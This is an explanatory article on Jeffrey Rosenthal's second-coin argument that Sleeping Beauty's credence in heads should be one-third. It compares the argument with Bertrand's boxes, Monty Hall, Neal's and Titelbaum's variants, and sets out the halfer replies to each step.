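# Jeffrey Rosenthal's Sleeping Beauty variants and the argument for one-third

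## The Sleeping Beauty problem and what Rosenthal's paper claims

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and philosophy. A woman goes to sleep knowing that experimenters will wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that a drug will make her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some people answer 1/2 because the coin is fair, while others answer 1/3 because wakings after tails are twice as common as wakings after heads.

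The philosopher Adam Elga gave the puzzle its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already used a version of it in 1997, as an example in a paper on decisions with imperfect memory. They gave reasons for two different answers and did not choose between them. The name came from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. When the mathematician Peter Winkler surveyed the debate in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), there were about 100 articles on the problem.

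Philosophers care about the puzzle because Beauty does not know what day it is, as well as not knowing how the coin landed. Most evidence concerns what the world is like, for instance whether a coin landed heads. But if the coin landed tails, her Monday and Tuesday wakings belong to the same history of the world and differ only in her place in it. Philosophers call this kind of information self-locating, and they disagree about how, or whether, the ordinary rules of probability apply to it.

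### The problem in Rosenthal's version

Jeffrey S. Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, sets out his version of the problem in *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2008). Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair nickel. If it shows heads, they interview her on Monday only. If it shows tails, they interview her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday interview. At each interview they wake her briefly and ask for the probability that the nickel showed heads. She knows the procedure in advance, but during an interview she does not know the day, the result of the toss or whether she has been interviewed before.

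The number she gives is a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Thirders hold that her credence in heads should be 1/3, and halfers hold that it should be 1/2.

Both camps use the same two rules. Conditioning is the rule for revising the probability of A after learning B: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The law of total probability gives the probability of A as a weighted average. One lists alternatives of which exactly one must be true, finds the probability of A under each, and weights it by the probability of that alternative.

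Both rules apply to a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1889 and that Rosenthal discusses in his paper. There are three boxes. One holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a gold coin and a silver coin. Somebody picks a box at random, draws one of its coins at random, and finds that the coin is gold. The probability that the box is the mixed one is 1/3, but many people say 1/2, since only two boxes could have produced a gold coin.

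The chance of drawing a gold coin is (1/3)(1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2, by the law of total probability. The chance of picking the mixed box and then drawing its gold coin is (1/3)(1/2) = 1/6. The probability that the box is the mixed one, given that the coin is gold, is therefore (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. Counting coins makes this less surprising, since there are three gold coins, each equally likely to be drawn, and only one of them is in the mixed box.

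### The case for one-half

Everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 before she goes to sleep. She also knows that the experimenters will wake her at least once, whichever way the nickel lands. When they wake her, she seems to learn nothing that she did not already expect, so she seems to have no reason to change her credence. The philosopher David Lewis defended this answer of 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga.

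*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of 1/2, presents the argument as conditioning. The probability that Beauty wakes is 1, both given heads and overall, so the probability of heads given that she wakes is (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2. The same formula looks awkward for thirders. It gives 1/3 only if the probability that Beauty wakes given heads is at most 2/3, yet the experimenters are certain to wake her.

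Halfers also argue from what Beauty can foresee. Under the weakest form of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "Reflection Principle", people who are sure what their credence will be tomorrow, and sure that they will neither gain new information nor suffer a mental mishap before then, should have that credence today. If Beauty is a thirder, she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday. By the principle, it should already be 1/3 on Sunday, which is absurd for a fair coin. The drug does not count as a mental mishap here, because she does not take it until after the Monday waking. Elga accepts that the principle conflicts with the answer 1/3, and gives up the principle.

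### The case for one-third

The simplest argument for 1/3 counts wakings. In Winkler's version, if the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings, or a third, follow heads. Halfers accept these figures but reply that we should count tosses, half of which land heads, and that asking Beauty twice after tails does not affect the coin. Winkler finds this reply less convincing when the question is how likely it is to be Tuesday, because that question is about the waking itself. Still, the count alone cannot settle the dispute, which is over whether to divide by 150 wakings or 100 tosses.

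Elga's main argument does not depend on repeating the experiment. Beauty must be in exactly one of three situations: H1 (heads, and it is Monday), T1 (tails, and it is Monday), or T2 (tails, and it is Tuesday).

1. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, nothing in her experience would favour Monday over Tuesday, so P(T1) = P(T2).
2. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the experimenters could just as well wait and toss the coin on Monday night. So P(H1) = P(T1).
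3. All three are therefore equal, they add up to 1, and P(heads) = P(H1) = 1/3.

Conditioning on the day and applying the law of total probability gives the same result. It is now Monday with probability 2/3 and Tuesday with probability 1/3. Heads has probability 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so the probability of heads is (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(0) = 1/3.

Most objections are to the second line, and halfers split into two groups over it. Lewisian halfers give H1 a probability of 1/2 and T1 and T2 a probability of 1/4 each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, which is hard to defend because the coin may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers avoid this result by saying that her credence stays at 1/2 when she learns the day. They have to explain why she shouldn't update by conditioning, and Winkler lists several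 incompatible explanations. These difficulties are part of the reason that thirders hold the majority of published positions, as *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports.

Thirders still have to explain what changed between Sunday and Monday. Elga grants that Beauty gets no new information, in the sense of evidence that rules out some way the world might be. In his view, her credence changes because her place in time has become relevant to the coin. On waking, she would give heads 1/2 if she knew it was Monday and 0 if she knew it was Tuesday, so her overall credence has to lie between the two. Other thirders, among them Cian Dorr, Terry Horgan and Ruth Weintraub, say that she does learn something, namely that she is awake *now*, on a day that might have been a Tuesday after heads, when she would have been asleep. On Sunday she knew only that she would be awake at some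 point. If they are right, the halfer's calculation conditions on the wrong fact, though it is not obvious how to formulate the right one.

### Rosenthal's paper

Rosenthal set out to remove this difficulty. He dated his preprint August 2008 and revised it in March 2009, and *The Mathematical Intelligencer* published it later that year, in volume 31, pages 32–37. Most of his work concerns Markov chains and computer simulation, and his own list of publications labels this paper "Philosophy".

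Rosenthal reports that his first reaction to the puzzle was 1/2, but his paper argues for 1/3, so it is wrong to describe it as an embarrassment for thirders. Winkler's survey places it among the mathematical arguments on the thirder side and calls those arguments plausible to a mathematician. Opponents also read it as an argument for 1/3. *The sleeping beauty problem* (2014), a blog post critical of how statisticians handle the puzzle, names Rosenthal as one of the "eminent statisticians" convinced of 1/3. No text has been found in which Rosenthal, or anyone citing him, presents a case as a mystery for thirders.

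Two other papers may explain the mix-up. In 2006, Roger White published "The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem: a challenge for thirders", whose title does describe an attack on the answer 1/3. The word "embarrassment" is associated with a variant that Michael Titelbaum introduced in 2012, which adds a second coin toss on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty. Ackermans (2025) explains in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that Titelbaum aimed the variant at double halfers.

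Rosenthal thinks the problem ought to be easy, because Beauty has to find the probability of heads given that she is "currently being interviewed", and conditional probability is well understood. In Bertrand's puzzle the corresponding phrase is "the coin is gold", which is either true or false of each run of the experiment and has a definite probability. "Currently being interviewed" is less clear. If it means that Beauty has at least one interview, its probability is 1 and the answer is 1/2. Mariolis (2014), in *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, defends 1/2 on roughly this basis, arguing that the one toss has two possible outcomes and a Monday waking happens under both, so it is no evidence about either. But a run that lands tails contains two interviews, and Beauty is in one of them without knowing which. A list of outcomes containing only "heads" and "tails" doesn't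 distinguish between those two interviews.

One could expand the list to H1, T1 and T2, but the two sides disagree about how probable each one is. In Elga's argument, each has probability 1/3. Mariolis, when he models Beauty's uncertainty about the day, gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

Rosenthal compares this with the Monty Hall problem, where the difficulty is also which fact to condition on. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows that it is empty. The host must avoid both the car and the contestant's door, and picks at random if two doors are left. People who condition on "the car is not behind door 3" get 1/2 for door 1. But the contestant has also learned that the host *chose* door 3, and conditioning on that choice gives (1/3)(1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3.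 Stating the host's rules settles the dispute. In Sleeping Beauty everybody already knows the rules, but Rosenthal thinks it is still unclear, "even upon careful reflection", what to condition on.

Nor does he think that the principle of indifference can fill the gap. This principle assigns equal probabilities to alternatives that one has no means of telling apart, and in Beauty's case the result depends on which alternatives one starts from:

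| Alternatives treated as equally likely | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| The nickel showed heads; the nickel showed tails | 1/2 |
| Heads and Monday; tails and Monday; tails and Tuesday | 1/3 |
| The interview is on Monday; the interview is on Tuesday | 1/4 |

The last figure comes from giving Monday 1/2 and then dividing that equally between heads and tails, so heads gets (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4. Tuesday adds nothing to this because there is no Tuesday interview after heads. Hardly anyone defends 1/4, but the principle alone gives no reason to prefer the other two rows. This objection is weaker against Elga's argument than it may seem, because he applies indifference only to T1 and T2, which belong to the same possible world, and gets the equality of H1 and T1 from the fairness of the coin.

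Rosenthal was not satisfied with the usual argument from betting odds either. He changes the story slightly by adding a second coin, which has no effect on how often the experimenters interview Beauty but gives her a definite event to condition on. The answer 1/3 was already familiar, and he presents his contribution as a short mathematical justification of it with as little philosophy as possible. He expected some readers to still believe 1/2 after reading the paper.

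## Rosenthal's argument from a second coin

Rosenthal starts with a simpler case, in which it is clear what to condition on, and then argues that Beauty's case is equivalent to it.

### The Sleeping Peon

Experimenters put a man, whom Rosenthal calls the Sleeping Peon, to sleep and toss a fair nickel. If the nickel lands tails, they wake him and interview him. If it lands heads, they toss a second fair coin, a dime, and wake and interview him only if the dime lands tails. He is interviewed at most once, and there is no amnesia drug. At the interview, they ask him how likely it is that the nickel landed heads.

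All that the Peon learns is that he has an interview. This happens unless both coins land heads, so its probability is 3/4. The probability that the nickel lands heads and he still has an interview is 1/4, because the dime then has to land tails. Conditioning gives

P(nickel heads given interview) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

If the experimenters did this to 400 Peons, about 100 would sleep through the experiment. About 300 would wake, and the nickel would have landed heads for about 100 of them.

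An interview is twice as likely after tails as after heads, so a Peon would be wrong to answer 1/2 just because both results of the nickel are still possible. People make the same mistake when they answer 1/2 in Bertrand's three-box puzzle, and Downey, in *Bertrand's Boxes*, calls it a "likelihood fallacy". Rosenthal had already offered a rule for avoiding it, the "Proportionality Principle", in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2005). Under this rule, if several alternatives start out equally likely, their probabilities after an observation are proportional to how likely the observation was under each. For the Peon, an interview was certain after tails and had a probability of 1/2 after heads, so the ratio is 2 to 1 and the probability of heads is 1/3.

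Halfers can accept all of this, because the Peon might have slept through the experiment, whereas Beauty was certain to wake. Conditioning on something that was certain to happen never changes a probability. Rosenthal therefore uses the dime to create an event in Beauty's experiment that might not have happened.

### The dime and the four steps

The nickel determines, as before, whether the experimenters interview Beauty once or twice. If it lands tails, they place the dime heads up for the Monday interview and turn it tails up for the Tuesday interview. If the nickel lands heads, they toss the dime once at the start and leave it as it fell. The dime does not affect when they wake Beauty, who cannot see it and may not know that it exists.

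| Nickel | Probability | Dime during Monday interview | Dime during Tuesday interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/4 | Heads | No interview |
| Heads | 1/4 | Tails | No interview |
| Tails | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |

Rosenthal calls an interview a "heads-interview" if the dime shows heads during it. After tails there is exactly one heads-interview, and after heads there is either one or none, with equal probability. The number of interviews the Peon has follows the same pattern.

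The argument then has four steps:

1. The Peon, when interviewed, gives nickel heads a probability of 1/3. (Probability theory.)
2. If the experimenters tell Beauty just before an interview that the dime shows heads, she is in the Peon's position, so she also says 1/3. The same holds if they tell her that it shows tails. (Axiom.)
3. Since she would say 1/3 whichever face she saw, she should say 1/3 without seeing the dime. (Probability theory.)
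4. A dime that she cannot see makes no difference to her probabilities, so she should also say 1/3 in the original problem, where there is no dime. (Axiom.)

Rosenthal calls it an "axiom" that people with identical relevant information assign identical probabilities. He thinks anyone who accepts this axiom and ordinary probability theory should be convinced that the answer is 1/3.

**Step 2.** When Beauty hears that the dime shows heads, she learns that this run of the experiment contains a heads-interview, which rules out the second row of the table. The remaining rows have probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, so the probability that the nickel shows heads is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. If she hears that the dime shows tails, she rules out the first row instead, and the arithmetic is the same.

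This also avoids the dispute over whether to count wakings or tosses. In 400 runs there are about 300 heads-interviews, with at most one per run. About 100 of these follow nickel heads, so the answer is 1/3 whether one counts interviews or runs.

Beauty does learn slightly more than the Peon, because she learns not only that a heads-interview takes place in this run but also that she is in it now. If she knows how the experimenters handle the dime, she can also work out that it is Monday, since the dime never shows heads on Tuesday. Rosenthal has to assume that none of this is evidence about how the nickel landed. When the dime shows heads, the assumption looks safe, because every heads-interview is on Monday whichever way the nickel landed. When the dime shows tails, the interview is on Monday if the nickel landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails, so she cannot work out the day.

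The statistician Radford Neal, also at Toronto, had used a similar idea about shared information in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He gives Beauty a companion, the Prince. The experimenters wake the Prince on both days however the coin lands, and they erase his memory of Monday too. If the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is also awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake was 1 after tails and only 1/2 after heads. Beauty can talk to him, so they have the same information, and Neal sees no reason for her to give a different answer. Neal then asks whether it matters if the Prince is behind a curtain, or is not there at all. Removing the Prince plays the same part in Neal's argument as removing the dime does in step 4.

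**Step 3.** Here Rosenthal uses the law of total probability:

P(nickel heads) = P(dime heads)(1/3) + P(dime tails)(1/3) = 1/3.

Rosenthal doesn't have to say how likely the dime is to show heads, because the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever they are. He therefore needs no principle of indifference, which is an advantage over Elga's argument, where the Monday and Tuesday wakings after tails must be equally likely.

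Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, defend the same kind of inference under the name "Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle". If you would give a claim probability r on learning that C is true, and also on learning that C is false, you should give it probability r now. This is a theorem when "on learning" means conditional probability in the strict sense. They think the principle holds for any reasonable person even if the probability you would give a claim on learning something can differ from your conditional probability, and they mention that a set of three bets can be used against anyone who violates it.

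Suppose, for example, that Beauty gives nickel heads 1/2 without seeing the dime but would give it 1/3 after seeing either face. By her own lights, these are fair prices at which to sell three bets:

- For 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the nickel landed tails.
- For 33 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the nickel landed heads, with the money returned unless the dime shows heads.
- For 33 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the nickel landed heads, with the money returned unless the dime shows tails.

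Exactly one of the last two bets stands, so she keeps 83 cents. She then pays out $1 however the nickel landed, and so loses 17 cents at every interview.

The formula in step 3 depends on what "dime heads" means. In step 2 it was enough that a heads-interview took place at some point in the run. But after tails there is both a heads-interview and a tails-interview, so the two events can occur together, and their probabilities sum to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The law of total probability requires mutually exclusive alternatives. Rosenthal therefore defines "dime heads" as the event that the dime shows heads during "the particular interview under consideration". This makes the alternatives exclusive, but it brings back the present interview, which he had found hard to express mathematically in the original problem.

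Rosenthal objected that betting arguments don't account for the amnesia drug. If Beauty wins $1 on tails and loses $2 on heads at each interview, she breaks even on average, which suggests a probability of 1/3 for heads. But she would also break even on these bets if she could remember Monday, and then 1/3 would clearly be wrong, since on Tuesday she would know that the nickel had landed tails.

The dime argument does not have this fault, because it gives 1/3 only when Beauty cannot tell a first interview from a second. If she keeps her memory and is at her first interview, she knows it is Monday. If she then sees the dime showing heads, her probability that the nickel landed heads is 1/3, as before. If she sees the dime showing tails, she knows that the nickel landed heads, because after nickel tails the dime always shows heads on Monday. The dime shows heads on Monday with probability 3/4,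 so before she sees it, her probability that the nickel landed heads should be (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 1/2.

**Step 4.** Rosenthal says that Beauty might not know about the dime, but then she could hardly reason about what she would say if she saw it. The argument is easier to follow if she knows the arrangement at step 3 and the experimenters take the dime away at step 4. The axiom then has to cover the difference between knowing about a hidden dime and having no dime at all. Since the dime is hidden and does not affect her interviews, it is hard to see how knowing about it could tell her anything about the nickel.

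Rosenthal notes that the device has something in common with "Technicolor Beauty", a variant with coloured papers in Michael Titelbaum's *Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008).

### Choosing the day at random

Rosenthal adds two related cases. In "randomised Sleeping Beauty", the experimenters still interview Beauty on both days if the nickel lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss the dime and interview her only once, on Monday if the dime lands heads and on Tuesday if it lands tails.

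Before the experiment, nickel tails has probability 1/2, and nickel heads with a Monday interview and nickel heads with a Tuesday interview have probability 1/4 each. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can rule out the last of these, which leaves nickel heads with probability (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. If she learns that it is Tuesday, she gets 1/3 in the same way. By the law of total probability, she should say 1/3 without knowing the day. (At one point Rosenthal's preprint says that the Monday interview requires the dime to show tails. It should say heads, but the slip does not affect the result.)

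In this version the day replaces the dime, so Beauty needs no extra object in the room. But the experimenters no longer follow the original procedure, because she may now be interviewed on Tuesday after heads. Rosenthal replies that the day of the single interview is irrelevant, so the two problems are equivalent.

The original and randomised problems differ if Beauty learns that it is Monday. She should then give heads probability 1/3 in the randomised version but, according to Elga, 1/2 in the original. This is because a Monday interview after heads is certain in the original and has probability 1/2 in the randomised version. Rosenthal needs only the weaker claim that the two problems have the same answer when Beauty does not know the day.

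Button and colleagues, who do not cite Rosenthal, argue for that weaker claim using the same design, which they call "Toggled SB". They first imagine a version in which the single interview after heads is always on Tuesday. They see no reason for a halfer to treat this version differently from the original, so a halfer should answer 1/2 in both. The randomised version uses a coin to choose between these two experiments, so a halfer should also answer 1/2 there. This conflicts with the answer of 1/3 that Button and colleagues derive from their principle.

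### The sleeping twins

The other case replaces Beauty with twins, Beauty1 and Beauty2, asleep in separate soundproof rooms. If the nickel lands tails, the experimenters interview both twins. If the nickel lands heads, they toss the dime and interview only Beauty1 if the dime lands tails, or only Beauty2 if the dime lands heads.

Beauty1 is in exactly the Peon's position. She has an interview unless both coins land heads, so when she wakes she should give nickel heads 1/3. The same reasoning applies to Beauty2, with the faces of the dime reversed. Together, the twins have one interview after nickel heads and two after nickel tails, just as Beauty does in the original problem. This suggests that Beauty should say 1/3 too.

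Rosenthal finds this perhaps more intuitive than his main argument, but admits that it is "not completely definitive". Two people having one interview each is different from one person having two. Each twin might have slept through, so she learns something when she is interviewed. But it was already certain that at least one twin would be interviewed, and in that respect the original Beauty is more like the pair than like either twin. Applying the twins' answer to her requires treating her Monday and Tuesday interviews as if they belonged to different people.

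In Neal's "Sailor's Child" problem, a sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child by him. He tosses a coin and has a child with one of them if it lands heads, or with both if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he chooses the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child and know all this, but you don't know which city comes first or whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother was certain to have a child by him after tails and had an even chance after heads, so the probability that you are his only child is 1/3.

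One might object that you could never have observed your own absence. Neal suggests asking the mother, who could have found herself without a child and will reason the same way. He regards Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday, and thinks it does not matter that they are much more alike than half-siblings. Someone who rejects that comparison can still accept 1/3 for the twins and the sailor's child. Rosenthal's main argument does not need the comparison, because there is only one Beauty throughout and the dime distinguishes her interviews.

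### Comparison with Bertrand's box and Monty Hall

Rosenthal compares Sleeping Beauty with Bertrand's boxes and the Monty Hall problem because, in all three, many people first answer 1/2 but he thinks the right answer is 1/3.

His earlier article shows how much the host's rules matter in Monty Hall. In "Monty Fall", the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens door 3, which happens to be empty. The car is then behind the contestant's door, door 1, with probability 1/2. In "Monty Crawl", the host is tired and opens the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to open. If he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2, so door 1 has probability 0. If he opens door 2, door 1 has probability 1/2.

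Rosenthal uses these variants against a popular explanation of Monty Hall: door 1 started with probability 1/3, and the host was always going to open an empty door, so his doing so leaves that probability unchanged. Rosenthal calls this argument "shaky", although he repeats it in an aside in the Sleeping Beauty paper. In Monty Crawl, the host is also certain to open an empty door, yet the probability changes once the contestant sees which one. Halfers argue similarly that Beauty was always going to wake, so waking doesn't change the probability of heads. In Rosenthal's version with the dime, she is certain to be interviewed but not certain to have a heads-interview.

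The parallel is limited. In Monty Crawl, the host opens door 3 with probability 1/3 and door 2 with probability 2/3, so the contestant's possible later probabilities for door 1 average (1/3)(0) + (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3, which is door 1's initial probability. Bertrand used the same kind of reasoning to show that 1/2 was wrong in his puzzle. If seeing a gold coin raised the probability of the mixed box to 1/2, seeing a silver coin would too, and the probability would have to be 1/2 before anyone looked, when it is actually 1/3.

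Beauty's probabilities do not average out in this way, since she gives nickel heads 1/2 on Sunday but would give it 1/3 on seeing either face of the dime. In Bertrand's puzzle one draws a gold coin or a silver one, never both, whereas after nickel tails Beauty has one interview with each face showing. So step 3 has to refer to the present interview, and an analogy with the other two puzzles cannot settle the matter by itself.

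Rosenthal accepts that Sleeping Beauty, unlike the other two puzzles, "necessarily involves some sort of reformulation or philosophical analysis", and the dime is his reformulation. Mariolis says that no substitute problem is necessary, but he also adds something to the story. To get his probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, he supposes that after tails a random process selects one of the two wakings as Beauty's current one. The result therefore depends on which addition one accepts.

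## Halfer replies to the second-coin argument

Rosenthal's argument goes from the Peon to a Beauty who can see the dime, then to one who cannot, and finally to the original problem. Halfers accept that the Peon should say 1/3, so they have to reject one of these three steps. Which one they reject depends mostly on what they think Beauty learns when she hears that the dime shows heads.

### What Beauty learns from the dime

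Beauty learns that her current interview is a heads-interview. This implies the weaker fact that her run of the experiment contains a heads-interview. Every run in which the nickel lands tails contains one, but on the Tuesday of such a run she is not in that interview.

The table lists the four situations Beauty could be in, with the credences that a Lewisian halfer and a thirder give them before she hears about the dime.

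| Situation | Does the run contain a heads-interview? | Is this interview one? | Lewisian halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel heads, dime heads, Monday | Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Nickel heads, dime tails, Monday | No | No | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Nickel tails, dime heads, Monday | Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Nickel tails, dime tails, Tuesday | Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If the Lewisian halfer and the thirder condition on "this interview is a heads-interview", the halfer gets (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2 for nickel heads and the thirder gets (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, so neither changes their credence in nickel heads.

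Rosenthal gets 1/3 without using either column of credences. He starts from the probabilities that everyone accepts on Sunday and conditions on "the run contains a heads-interview", which has probability 3/4. A thirder who conditioned her waking credences on the same event would get (1/6) / (5/6) = 1/5. In 400 runs, about 500 interviews belong to runs with a heads-interview, and only 100 of those follow nickel heads. So the Peon's calculation carries over to Beauty only if Rosenthal's axiom applies and knowing about the dime leaves her with the same relevant information as the Peon.

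### Rejecting step 2

A Lewisian halfer can deny that the Peon's reasoning carries over to Beauty. The Peon has at most one interview, so for him "I am being interviewed" and "this run contains an interview" are equivalent. After nickel tails, Beauty has two interviews, and the dime shows heads at only one of them. The halfer therefore gives the dime a 1/2 chance of showing heads at the present interview, however the nickel landed. Seeing heads is then no evidence about the nickel, and Beauty's credence that it landed heads stays at 1/2.

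The source of the 1/2 after tails isn't obvious, since Beauty goes through both interviews and nothing picks one of them at random. The philosopher Darren Bradley has defended a figure of this kind by appealing to selection effects, in which the weight of an observation depends on how one came to make it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* reports Alastair Wilson's reply that Bradley's method works only for a quantum coin under the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome happens in some world.

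Frequencies are also a problem for this halfer. Halfers usually dismiss counts and bets because Beauty wakes twice after tails, so each tails result is counted or bet on twice. Jiaxuan Zhang's *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* compares counting wakings to a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. On average, a third of the winnings come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. Mariolis treats bets the same way. If Beauty pays $10 at each waking for a bet that returns $30 on heads, a halfer can agree that she breaks even on average, since (1/2)($20) + (1/2)(2 × −$10) = 0.

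Beauty sees the dime showing heads at most once per run. Suppose the experimenters offer her a bet only when she has seen it showing heads. The bet costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the nickel landed heads, which is a fair price for someone whose credence in that outcome is 1/2. In 400 runs she makes about 300 of these bets and wins about 100, so she pays about $150 and collects about $100. She can still insist that her credence differs from her betting odds, but she can't explain the difference by saying that she bets twice after tails.

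We can also test step 2 by imagining that the experimenters cancel all the tails-interviews. Beauty then has one interview after nickel tails, and one or none after nickel heads, depending on the dime. She is now exactly like the Peon and should say 1/3. If the experimenters restore the tails-interviews and tell her that she is not in one, the Lewisian halfer has to say that her credence should be 1/2. I find it hard to see why interviews she knows she is not in should make nickel heads more likely, and this seems to me the best reason for accepting step 2.

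Like Rosenthal, Mariolis is confident that ordinary probability theory can settle the problem, but he gets 1/2. He adds a random process to the story that selects which waking is Beauty's current one. If Beauty hears that it is Monday, he argues, she has evidence that a Monday waking occurs, but not that the process selected it. He concludes that she should base her answer on the coin toss and say 1/2.

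Mariolis does not discuss the dime in detail, but his rule seems to commit him to step 2. Under it, if Beauty hears that the dime shows heads, she should treat this as evidence only that a heads-interview occurs, which has probability 3/4. Conditioning on that gives 1/3. Since he also wants her to say 1/2 when she has not seen the dime, he would have to reject step 3.

### Rejecting step 3

Zhang does reject this step, in a reply to a similar argument by another thirder, Titelbaum. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) presents the "Technicolor Beauty" variant that Rosenthal mentions, in which a friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday evening. If the number is odd, the friend shows her a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, the order is reversed. She sees nothing when she is asleep.

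The coin can land heads or tails and the die odd or even, which gives four combinations, each with probability 1/4. If Beauty sees red, she rules out heads with an even number, because she would then have seen blue on Monday and slept through Tuesday. The probability of heads is now (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. If she sees blue, she rules out heads with an odd number and gets 1/3 again. Titelbaum concludes that she should say 1/3 in any case, and that the die, which has nothing to do with the coin, cannot have changed the answer.

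Unlike Rosenthal's dime, the papers never give away the day, because the order of the colours is random.

Zhang accepts that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 whether she sees red or blue, but objects to averaging the two answers. After tails she sees both colours, so seeing red and seeing blue are not mutually exclusive. Each has probability 3/4, and these probabilities cannot serve as weights because they add up to more than 1.

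If "dime heads" means only that the run contains a heads-interview, one can even get the halfer's answer from the dime. After nickel heads there is a heads-interview or a tails-interview, but never both, so the probability of nickel heads is (3/4)(1/3) + (3/4)(1/3) = 1/2. This is correct, but it is only the probability that a fair coin lands heads in a run of the experiment, which nobody disputes. Zhang's own calculation doesn't help either. It works backwards from 1/3 = (1/2)P(heads) / (3/4) to P(heads) = 1/2, but it gets the 3/4 by assuming that heads has probability 1/2.

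Rosenthal avoids the overlap by defining "dime heads" in terms of the interview under consideration. However, he introduces this definition after comparing Beauty with the Peon, and in that comparison Beauty learns "that a heads-interview did indeed occur". A halfer can fairly object that the meaning of "dime heads" changes between steps 2 and 3. If it describes the run, step 2 is sound and step 3 fails. If it describes the present interview, step 3 is sound, but the Peon's calculation no longer proves step 2.

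Rosenthal needs his axiom to close this gap, so even the middle of his argument relies on more than probability theory. The example of the cancelled interviews supports him, but a halfer can reject the axiom without making a mistake in arithmetic.

Someone who accepts step 2 and rejects step 3 has another problem. Beauty's credence is 1/2 when she wakes, and she knows before she looks at the dime that it will drop to 1/3 whichever face she sees. Halfers use the Reflection Principle to criticise thirders for a similar drop between Sunday and Monday, and the same criticism seems to apply to this position.

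Winkler explains the thirder's drop with an example. Fred's town sounds a siren at 7:00 if school is closed for snow. Fred wakes much earlier, without a clock, and gives a snow day a probability of 1/2. As time passes in silence, he becomes less confident of a snow day, and by 6:59 he may be down to 1/3. He knows in advance that his estimate will be lower at 6:59, but this is no reason to lower it now, because he cannot tell when it is 6:59. Winkler says that Beauty likewise cannot tell when it is Monday, unless somebody tells her. But she can tell when she is looking at the dime, so this explanation doesn't help the halfer.

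### Rejecting step 4

The most serious objection to removing the dime is that a Beauty who can see it faces a different problem from the original, because the dime makes her two interviews after tails look different.

Jessi Cisewski and four co-authors argue in *Sleeping Beauty's credences* (2016) that such differences matter. According to Winkler, they think one can defend 1/2, 1/3 or anything in between, depending on whether everything Beauty knows, including how bad her indigestion is, would be exactly the same on both days.

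Neal's method of "full non-indexical conditioning" shows how indigestion could affect the answer. Under this method, Beauty should condition on everything she remembers and experiences, however trivial, except "indexical" information about her own place in the world, such as what day it is. In one of his examples, a fly crawls up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Beauty has two chances to have exactly her current experiences after tails, but only one after heads. If those experiences are improbable enough, they are about twice as likely to occur at some time after tails as after heads, so heads has a probability of about 1/3.

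The fly plays the same role as a visible dime. But Neal conditions only on what happens in the run. He doesn't need to average over what Beauty might have seen, because she always has some particular experience to condition on. Zhang's objection about weights therefore doesn't apply to Neal's argument.

*Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, an online essay, works out the general case. Suppose that Beauty has a probability p of having a particular set of experiences on any day when she is awake, and that the two days are independent. After heads, the probability that she has them at some time is p. After tails it is 2p − p², because p² is the chance that she has them on both days. The probability of heads is therefore

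p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1 / (3 − p).

For a human being p is tiny, so the answer is just above 1/3. It is exactly 1/3 if the experimenters make sure the days differ, for example by putting a white marble on her nightstand on one day and a black one on the other. If they make the days exactly alike, the answer is 1/2.

So on this approach, a visible dime makes a real difference only if Beauty's two days would otherwise be almost identical. Rosenthal's version does not require that, so the days could also differ in small ways, such as a fly in the room or indigestion.

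If the days do begin as perfect copies, the approach has the same difficulty as rejecting step 3. In the essay's example, Beauty is an AI whose only experience after waking is a string of random 0s and 1s. Her credence in heads is 1/2 before the first digit. By the formula, it falls to 2/5 after one digit and 4/11 after two, and it continues to fall towards 1/3. She can predict each drop, because either digit has the same effect.

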